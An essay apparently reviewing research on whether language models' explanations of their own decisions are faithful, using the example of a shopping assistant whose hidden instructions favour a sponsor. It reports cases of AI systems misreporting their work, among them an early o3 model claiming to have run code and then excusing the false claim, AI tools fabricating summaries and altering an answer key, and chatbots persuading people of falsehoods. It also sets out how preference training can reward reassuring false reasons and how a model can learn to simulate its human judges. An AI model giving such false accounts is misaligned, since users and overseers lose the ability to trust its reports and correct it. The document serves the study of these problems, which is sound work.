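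That access has limits. Language models process text in layers, and when a model processes a new token, each layer can use only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. Results from the last layers therefore become available when little processing remains. If both laptops were likely and a random draw decided between them, the choice is the only record of the draw. The model also may not draw on the earlier results it can access, since learning to predict human writing gave it no obvious reason to use them before answering "why?".

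A model can also get its reasons right by inference, without introspection. The sponsorship line is part of the text, so an assistant could reread it and answer, "My instructions favour this brand, which may have affected my choice." It would be reasoning from general knowledge about causes, as Nisbett and Wilson thought their participants did, but it would still have told the student what she needed to know. Sarkar accepts that people successfully explain their behaviour to each other without mentioning neurons. If inference counts as explanation, it is too strong to say that models "cannot explain" their decisions, and researchers can measure how often models name the real factors.

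### A worked example of the counterfactual test

Suppose a model reads the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and predicts that he is at high risk of heart disease. It explains that his blood pressure was the reason, and adds that at 130 it would have predicted low risk. To test this, one changes the record and asks again. Each question has to go into a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier prediction may be influenced by it. Imagine these results:

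| Age | Blood pressure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 135 | High risk |
| 60 | 110 | Low risk |
| 60 | 120 | Low risk |
| 60 | 130 | High risk |
| 50 | 135 | Low risk |

The explanation is right that blood pressure mattered, since lowering it to 120 changes the prediction. Its claim about 130 is false, and it omits age, which also mattered. Because one short self-explanation can be partly right, partly wrong and incomplete, a single verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is often too coarse to record all three.

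Miles Turpin and colleagues began the modern run of tests on whether language models report what influenced their answers with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In a second test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. In both tests, the models used their chains of thought to justify the wrong answers on other grounds, and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

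Later models fall for such tricks less often. A test that works by fooling a model reveals little once the model stops being fooled, even if its explanations have not improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote the model card (a document that a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

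The counterfactual test also can't distinguish between two procedures that always give the same answer, because it only compares inputs with outputs. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model. The clearest result so far comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

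Carrying the 1 is a valid way to reach 95, and changing the two numbers would not have revealed that the model used a different method. The model had learned one way to add and, separately, had learned from human writing how people say they add. The tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the model, so it shows only part of what the model does, but the two procedures differ so much that this limitation is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

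### What would have changed the answer

If a model can accurately report its criteria for a decision, it should also be able to identify a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to do this for predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They limited each task to between two and four features so that they could collect a model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. These predictions showed exactly where each model's answer changed, and the researchers could compare that with where the model reported it would change.

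When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always supplied one that worked, but it was usually far bigger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. In 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it described the largest house the task allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Anyone with a basic knowledge of houses could have given that answer, and it doesn't show at what point o3's prediction changes.

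When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model did better than 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3 70B failed on the income task because its predictions change with the wording of the question, which would leave it no fixed decision boundary to report. When they reworded the question, 91% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 new wordings.

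Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. The texts were film reviews, which the models labelled positive or negative, and pairs of sentences, for which they judged how one sentence related to the other. Larger models succeeded more often, and the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text.

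These findings are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues count an edit as faithful if it flips the prediction, and the models in the 2025 study also met that standard when they weren't asked for the smallest change. With free text, it is impossible to try every edit, so nobody knows whether a smaller one would have worked. Turning a good review into a bad one may also depend more on a model's knowledge of film reviews than on its knowledge of itself. Larger models more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as important, which would be expected if they were better at the task in general.

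When the researchers made a model name the key evidence before editing, its edits became smaller and matched human annotations more closely, but they flipped the model's own prediction less consistently. The prompt made the explanations look better to people but, if anything, made them less faithful.

### What an option is said to lack

Models, like people, often justify a choice by saying what was wrong with the alternative. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests such statements using trivia questions whose possible answers, the "candidates", each have a short profile. A model picks one candidate and names something missing from the profile of another. Rastogi then adds the missing fact to that profile and asks again. If the stated reason affected the choice, the model should now choose the rejected candidate more often than it does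 when the added sentence is irrelevant.

In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. The model wrote that it had ruled out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile didn't include the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect. So the stated reason affected the model's choice, although the film it switched to wasn't one of the two in the question.

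The results are mixed. For three models choosing among four options, the missing fact moved the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, with a wide confidence interval of 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options. The strongest result, which was unrelated to the content of the reason, came with six options. An irrelevant sentence drew the model towards an option more when it appeared in the profile the model had criticised than in one the model had never mentioned.

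About 32% of the specific rejections were also false, since the profile did contain what the model said was missing. Models mostly gave this kind of reason because someone had asked for it. They gave one for 21% of questions unprompted and for 72.5% when Rastogi asked directly, and the error rate was the same in both cases.

These were small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An early version of Rastogi's software sometimes recorded their choices incorrectly. In 17% of the responses that could be checked, it recorded the option the model had just rejected. If the mistake had gone unnoticed, the study would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

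### Self-criticism and reported strain

A model that admits its mistakes sounds more trustworthy than one that makes excuses. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) offers evidence on whether such admissions are informative. Three students had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes, then told them the correct matches and asked why they had chosen theirs.

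DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained a word beginning "stereotyp-" and 108 opened by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate model when it saw the texts without any context, with 23% of its assignments correct, and the most confident, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and used a "stereotyp-" word in 18 of 96 explanations.

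Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of the process behind the judgement, but the evidence for this is limited. DeepSeek's diagnosis that it had stereotyped may well have been correct, since it did tend to assign the formal answer to an adult. But by then the model had seen the right ages, and anyone comparing them with its guesses could have reached the same diagnosis. The study shows that fluent self-criticism is no sign of good judgement, but it doesn't establish whether the criticism is true. It also rests on three short texts and on counting keywords.

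*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested what models report about their condition rather than their reasons for a decision. Across 200 runs, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action they rated their own strain from 1 to 7. Some had a tool described as resetting their internal processing and clearing built-up strain. The tool did nothing, but the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. Ratings fell less after a neutral status check.

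The description alone produced the effect, even when the tool returned a bland message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language and rate only actual progress. Szeider allows that the ratings may instead faithfully track some internal state that the description alters. Either way, a user couldn't tell from the ratings whether the task was going any better. Something similar could happen to the shopping assistant if its instructions described it as impartial.

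### Explanations that help others predict a model

Most of these tests look for errors. Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do next, and this has produced the best evidence in favour of self-explanations.

In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and so on, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. They then took a similar record from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, and had five other models guess how the original model would judge it. The guessers tried once without the explanation and once with it, over 7,000 pairs of records. The score is the share of the guessers' errors that the explanation removes:

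gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guessers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. The result held when the researchers changed the guessers, the prompts and the similarity of the records, and when they replaced the explanations written for users with chains of thought.

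To check whether any sensible discussion of heart disease would have helped the guessers as much, Mayne and colleagues asked other models that had given the same answers to explain them. The original model's explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, by contrast, strangers guessed the effect of the passage from *Rabbit, Run* about as well as readers reported it.

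Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five guessers got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that swerving would kill the men, it swerved.

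In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two records differed in sex, race or age, characteristics the models are not supposed to use. They were about 1.4 times as common when the records differed in education. The researchers infer that the models mainly have trouble putting their criteria into words, and are not hiding prejudice.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information. It is weaker evidence about whether the laptop assistant would disclose the sponsor's influence. The customer's needs decide most recommendations and the sponsor decides only the close ones, so an assistant that always cited her needs would do well on this test. The models in the experiment also had no reason to leave a factor out. They wrote some of the explanations before their answers, so the results don't apply only to explanations given afterward.

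Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of a related answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 went on to apply. At other times, a persuasive detail led participants to abandon a correct guess.

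In the same study, models acting as guessers gained far more from the explanations, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people also answered, the model's guesses matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so the large benefits that Mayne and colleagues measured may not extend to human readers. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) cites earlier work in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model.

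The timing of a model's explanation also seems to matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model tried to predict how three small models would answer questions about a passage of text. Explanations written after the answer improved its predictions by 3 to 4.5 percentage points, while chains of thought, which are written before the answer, improved them by 18 to 24. Altering parts of the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the answer also helped more than asking the models afterwards, improving predictions by 10 to 17 points.

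Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but they also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18. So about three quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage and the task that would have helped with any of the models.

### Signs of access to internal states

The experiments so far compare what a model writes with how it behaves. To test for introspection directly, a researcher needs to know what is going on inside the model, which is easiest if the researcher put it there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic did this with several versions of the company's model, Claude.

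Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control text, and took the difference to represent "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model, Claude Opus 4.1, replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported noticing the thought before the pattern had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words.

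The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the right layer and strength. The models may have made up other details in their reports.

Lindsey's criteria for introspection require more than an accurate report. The report must also depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different report, and this dependence must run through the model's internal processing rather than through text it has already written. By this standard, an assistant that rereads its instructions and correctly suspects that the sponsorship line influenced its decision isn't introspecting, even if its answer is useful.

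Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as though the model had written it. When he asked about it, Claude Opus 4.1 said the word had been an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the text before the inserted word. This time the model said it had intended the word.

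So the model drew on its earlier internal states, the kind of access Sarkar thought it lacked, and did not judge only by how strange the word looked. But the experiment also shows how to make a model claim an output it never chose. "Bread" was also an easy switch to catch, more like replacing one of Johansson's photographs with a picture of a boat than with another face.

A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked, the model usually denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the output. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

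This result complicates the distinction between confabulation and lying, because the model's denial was false and the model contained information that it was false. It is unclear whether the model represented the denial as false, since the signal faded before it could affect the answer. The result also means that a model's claim to have no insight into itself is no more reliable than a claim to have it.

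These results don't establish that models know why they make their decisions. A model could notice that a concept is active without knowing whether it changed the decision. The injections were also strong and artificial, and Lindsey says it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary use.

### Agents asked what they did

People often ask an AI agent what it did, such as whether it ran code or searched files. Its answer can be false, even though reporting actions ought to be easier than giving reasons. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of o3 often described actions it could not have taken. It could not run code in those conversations, but it claimed to have run Python programs, sometimes on its own laptop.

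The model also defended these claims. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number, and the model supplied one that it said it had tested. When the user showed that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a mistake in copying out the result instead of admitting that it had run no test.

Transluce suggested several causes, some related to training, but one follows from how such systems handle text. A model like o3 writes a long chain of thought before each reply, and the system discards that reasoning before the next turn. When the user asks how the model got its number, the conversation still contains the number but not the reasoning behind it. This is like wiping the working off Levy and colleagues' whiteboard and leaving the result. The model can't rebuild its earlier internal states either, because it would need the missing text. Sarkar's condition holds almost completely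 here, and an honest answer would be that the model no longer has the information.

Transluce offered this as a hypothesis, but it can't be the whole explanation. Missing information accounts for why a model doesn't know how it got a number, but not for why it describes a laptop. The model could instead say that it doesn't know, and whether it does presumably depends on what its training encouraged.

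AI systems still give false accounts of their work. Lee reports that AI tools helping with the 2026 study on students' ages fabricated a summary of a code review, altered an answer key without saying so, and supplied an invented quotation as evidence. Lee caught these errors by checking the work by hand. A complete log of an agent's commands makes that kind of check fairly simple, because it shows whether the agent ran a program or opened a file. It doesn't show why the agent chose one program over another, so the user still has to ask the agent for its reasons.

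## Why readers' approval favours reassuring reasons

Someone who asks an AI system for its reasons usually has only the answer to judge by, and so do the raters in preference training. The reasons a model learns to give therefore depend partly on which reasons people approve of when they can't check them.

### Reasons that contain no information

In 1978, Ellen Langer and her colleagues published an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York. An experimenter asked to go first. When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so this reason added nothing to the request. Langer called such information "placebic".

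The empty reason stopped working when the favour was bigger. If the experimenter had more pages than the other person, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% agreed with the placebic one and 42% agreed with the real one. The groups were small, with only about 15 people in each group that produced the three higher percentages. Still, it makes sense that people would accept an empty reason for a small favour but pay attention to the reason's content when agreeing would take more of their time.

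Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype nutrition app that gave them advice with no explanations, real explanations, or empty ones that contained no information about how the app had chosen. Participants seemed to trust the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With roughly ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, so this is weak evidence. The shopping assistant's reason, "It best fits your needs", is nearly empty too, since the assistant could say it about any laptop it recommended.

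People may say they trust an AI system without acting on its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues measured what people did with such advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A developer who counted only how often users accepted the advice would have concluded that the explanations were a success.

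### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations supporting false claims. In an online experiment, 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label calling the statement true or false, while others also saw an explanation.

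For news headlines, a wrong label from an AI raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. When the AI also explained the wrong label, belief in false headlines rose by another 0.32 points and belief in true ones fell by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not noticeably better protected. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after the AI argued that it was true.

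Deceptive explanations also shifted ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The paper's title reports this result, but the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance. They suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or more emotional. The difference could also come from the measure, which counted movement in either direction. Someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move when the AI agrees with them.

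The researchers produced these explanations by giving GPT-3, an early language model, a headline followed by "This is true because" or "This is false because", and letting it finish the sentence. The model was supplying reasons for a verdict it had been given. Even the honest explanations were therefore rationalisations that didn't describe how any system had assessed the headline, and readers couldn't have known this from the text.

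Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, also chose the answer before asking for reasons. They took 500 common-sense questions, picked a second-best answer to each, and told models to convince an audience that it was correct. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The right answer was "control", but ChatGPT argued that "trouble" was "definitely" correct because governments face many challenges.

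Raters scored how convincing the wrong answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanations. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's. The three starting scores should have been similar, because the raters were judging the same wrong answers. Instead, the gap between the lowest and highest was larger than any of the increases, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Raters also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Apparently an explanation can support a wrong answer without containing much that looks false, as happened with the laptop recommendation.

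Newer models have produced similar results in conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it, and allowed to lie. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth across several models. People who talked to the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative than people who talked to the debunking one did, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

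Those ratings are more relevant here than the changes in belief because they are close to what preference training collects. The experiment also found effects that favoured the truth. Debunking produced more large changes in belief than promoting the conspiracy did, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the misleading conversation. Debunking also had a large positive effect on participants' mock social media posts, while promoting the conspiracy had little effect.

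An answer's style can earn approval even when its content is wrong. According to Radboud University's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

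These experiments show that readers reward fluency and argument even when the conclusion is wrong, but they all concern claims about the world or advice on a task. None had people rate an unflattering true reason for a system's choice against a pleasant false one. They therefore don't show whether readers would mark down an assistant that admits to having a sponsor. Readers might punish it for the sponsorship or reward it for the admission.

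### When readers become more careful

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check than the maze was to solve. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, much as the people at Langer's photocopier seem to have done.

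Interfaces can also push people to think. Danry and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers limited access to an AI's recommendations on food choices, so that people had to reason for themselves first. This significantly reduced over-reliance, but people found it more demanding, which might put them off using the system. In another experiment, the AI presented the relevant information as a question instead of an explanation. This improved people's ability to spot logically flawed statements, and they did better than people given causal explanations by a system that was always right.

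Readers can sometimes detect a bad argument without help. In the 2025 experiment, participants believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the reason given did not logically support the verdict than when it did. Invalid logic made no significant difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

Checking facts also helps, if people do it. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a warning icon, some an optional button for verifying the information, and some a button they had to click before they could continue. McVerry reports that trust fell only among those who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button used it. Some of these people may have been doubtful already, so the button probably explains only part of their scepticism.

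In each of these cases, readers could check the explanation against something, such as the maze, the rules of logic or other evidence. The student can check only the laptop's specifications, and finding them correct might even make her trust the assistant's reason more.

### When a false reason pays

The incentive can be written as a comparison between what a false reason gains and what it risks. It pays when

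w × (s_false − s_true) > p × c

Here s_false is readers' rating of the false reason, and s_true is their rating of the true one. The weight w is the amount each rating point adds to the training reward. On the other side, p is the probability that whoever assigns the reward catches the false reason, and c is the penalty if they do. Dividing both sides by c gives the chance of detection below which the false reason has a higher expected reward than the true one.

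Suppose raters grade the shopping assistant's answers out of ten, using invented scores for illustration. "It best fits your needs" gets 8. "The shop told me to favour this brand, and that tipped the choice" gets 4, because it is awkward and casts doubt on the advice. "I don't know why I chose it" gets 3. If w is 1 and c is 10, the false reason gains 4 points over the true one but carries an expected penalty of 10p, so it has the higher expected score when p is below 0.4. It gains 5 points over "I don't know", so it has the higher expected score there when p is below 0.5.

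| Chance of being caught | Average reward for the false reason | True reason | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Average scores are the right ones to compare because a reward model's only input is text. Raters give a false reason a low score if they catch it and a high score if they don't, but the text is the same in both cases, so the reward model can do little better than learn a score in between. If raters catch one false reason in ten, the false reason still averages 7, well above the score for the true one.

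If the chance of detecting a false reason is between 0.4 and 0.5, an assistant that knows its real reason does best by giving it. An assistant that doesn't know its real reason still does better by giving a false one than by admitting ignorance. So with these numbers, teaching a model to say "I don't know" requires better detection than teaching a model with good self-knowledge to tell the truth.

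The ignorant assistant has a stronger incentive to give a reassuring reason if its guesses are sometimes right. Suppose the customer's needs decided the matter in half of all cases. If the assistant always names those needs, its answer is false only half the time and earns an average reward of 8 − 5p. That is more than the 3 it would earn by admitting ignorance, unless raters catch every false reason, which is unrealistic.

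The ratings are the least certain part of the example. If raters gave the admission about the sponsor an 8 for candour, the gain from hiding it, which is the left side of the inequality, would be zero. If they gave it a 1, the system would benefit on average from giving the false reason whenever the chance of detection was below 0.7.

In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish scepticism (recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking), verification (using another source to check it) and reliance (using it in a decision), which chatbot researchers often confuse. Only scepticism and verification contribute to p, the chance of detection. Someone can doubt an answer and still rely on it, and her doubt doesn't threaten the assistant unless she acts on it.

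Detection also requires that the check be capable of exposing the falsehood. This gives

p = (chance of doubting) × (chance of checking, if in doubt) × (chance that the check exposes the false reason)

A reader who checks a claim about cancer and ginger will probably find the error, so the last factor is high. If half of all readers checked such claims and every check succeeded, p would be 0.5, enough for the expected penalty to exceed the gain under the invented payoffs. The last factor is close to zero for the assistant's account of its own choice. If half of all readers checked that account and one check in fifty exposed it as false, p would be 0.01. The expected penalty would then be 0.1 points against a gain of 4, and the penalty would have to exceed 400 points for the truth to score higher.

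The penalty also has to reach the training process. A customer who works out months later that a sponsor influenced the advice may stop using the shop, but her discovery doesn't lower any score unless someone reports it to the developers.

### Selection without intent

This argument requires only that an assistant's answers vary and that a process keeps the ones with higher scores. The assistant doesn't have to weigh up its options and decide to mislead people, although words like "pays" and "gains" suggest that it does.

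Suppose an assistant starts out fairly honest. When customers ask about its sponsored recommendations, it gives the true reason 60% of the time, the reassuring false one 30% of the time, and "I don't know" 10% of the time. These numbers are invented too. The developer doesn't train it any further, but has it generate four answers to each question and shows the customer the one with the highest rating. The reassuring answer wins whenever it appears among the four. The chance that it doesn't appear is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so customers see it about 76% of the time, even though the model still generates it only 30% of the time.

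Preference training builds a similar shift into the model. In theory, the best balance between high scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting point multiplies each answer's original share by a factor that grows with its score:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty for drifting. Suppose β is 2 and readers rate the reassuring answer 8, the true one 4 and "I don't know" 3. The reassuring answer then rises from 30% to about 77%, while the true one falls from 60% to 21% and "I don't know" falls from 10% to 2%. The calculation doesn't refer to what the model wants or believes. Real training only approximates this formula, and experiments on models whose explanations a judge grades have tested how much of the effect occurs in practice.

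Vidotto (2026) makes the same point about models' false statements in general. In *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto argues that readers feel that someone is deceiving them because models learn to produce plausible language, later training rewards helpful and persuasive answers, and readers rely too much on automated systems. *New sources of inaccuracy* contrasts human misinformation, which researchers attribute to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, with a language model's errors, which come from predicting likely words.

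That contrast is less sharp when a model has been through preference training. Raters' choices reflect their biases and hopes, and training passes these on to the model. If raters like being told that advice was tailored to them, the assistant will tend to say that it was. Its answers may then look like motivated reasoning, with the motive coming from the raters.

Readers rate an answer on how it reads, whatever process inside the model produced it, so selection by ratings does not rule out lying either. If one version of the assistant gave the reassuring reason out of ignorance and another gave it while internally representing it as false, both would get an 8. By the definitions used earlier, the first would be confabulating and the second lying, but the ratings would encourage both equally.

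### Overseers who know less than the system

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, identified this difficulty before chatbots became common. In 2016, Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. A person trains a system by scoring its actions, but the system may have information about an action that the person lacks, and the score can't reflect it.

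For example, suppose a system writes stories and a judge rewards it for originality. The system could plagiarise a passage from an obscure book, and the judge would have to find that book to notice. Even a judge who is cleverer than the system could fail, because the judge lacks information rather than intelligence. Christiano later argued that an overseer could reward a system adequately if the overseer knew everything the system knew.

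For the shopping assistant, a developer could easily supply some of that information by showing raters the shop's hidden instructions. A rater who saw the sponsorship line would be more suspicious of "it best fits your needs". But the rater still couldn't tell from a single conversation whether the line had caused the recommendation, because the assistant would sometimes have recommended the same laptop without it.

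Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu developed the problem further in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and plans its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft internally, since this could help it predict the video. But a person watching the video would see a diamond and think it was safe.

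The developers want to ask whether the diamond is still there, so they train a "reporter", a further component that can read the predictor's internal states and answer questions in plain language. They train it on cases where people know the right answer, and reward it for agreeing with them. The report contrasts two reporters that could result. The direct translator works out what the predictor represents and reports it, while the human simulator works out what a person looking at the available evidence would believe and reports that instead.

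Ratings can't separate them. When the judge's belief is true, both reporters give the same answer and earn the same score. When the judge's belief is false, the translator contradicts the judge and the simulator agrees, so the simulator scores higher. However many answers the judge rates, then,

total score of the simulator ≥ total score of the translator

If the developers discard every case in which the judge might be wrong, the translator and the simulator score equally, and the training data gives no reason to prefer the translator. If they keep some of those cases, the data favours the simulator. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help. Better-informed judges would make the translator and the simulator agree more often, but the simulator could learn to predict those judges too.

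The report considers ways around this. For instance, developers could penalise reporters for using too much computation, since simulating a person's beliefs might take more of it than reading an answer from the predictor. The researchers looked for a situation in which each proposal would fail. This one would fail if the predictor represented the world so differently from people that translating its answer took more computation than simulating a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

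Developers have deliberately built something like a human simulator. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a system that played the video game Frogger and gave a reason for every move, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl had recorded people thinking aloud while they played, and trained a model to translate moves into similar explanations, so its reasons were what a person might have said when making the move. Riedl also recalls watching commentators explain what the Go-playing system AlphaGo was thinking. "That wasn't how AlphaGo worked," he says, but he still felt that the commentary was essential.

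When the student asks why the assistant chose the laptop, a human simulator would give the reason she would believe. She can see that the laptop meets her requirements, so it would say the laptop was the best fit. A direct translator would mention the sponsor if the assistant's internal states recorded the sponsor's influence.

The two problems differ on that condition. The predictor in the vault represents the theft because this improves its predictions. The shopping assistant has no comparable need to keep a record of what decided its choice, and the evidence on introspection is too weak to assume that it keeps one. If there is no such record, the developers would have to train the model to admit ignorance rather than to report what it knows, and admitting ignorance gets the lowest reward in the invented numbers above. The Qwen model that denied noticing an injected concept, while its middle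 layers showed signs of detecting it, looks more like the vault case.

### Where the argument is weaker

This argument applies only when the true reason would get a lower rating than some false one, which may not happen often. The student's needs decide most of an assistant's recommendations, and in those cases the reassuring answer is also the true one. This fits the finding by Mayne and colleagues that models' explanations usually help others predict their behaviour. The incentive to give a false reason arises in the remaining cases, where the real cause is embarrassing, commercially awkward or just strange, such as an option's position in a list.

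Telling the truth may also take less work. A person who lies has to invent a story and keep it consistent, and the result is often worse than the truth. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues added an instruction to give only accurate information, their chatbots became much less effective at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that much of their persuasiveness had come from the freedom to make things up. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, so a developer's other training can evidently outweigh later instructions.

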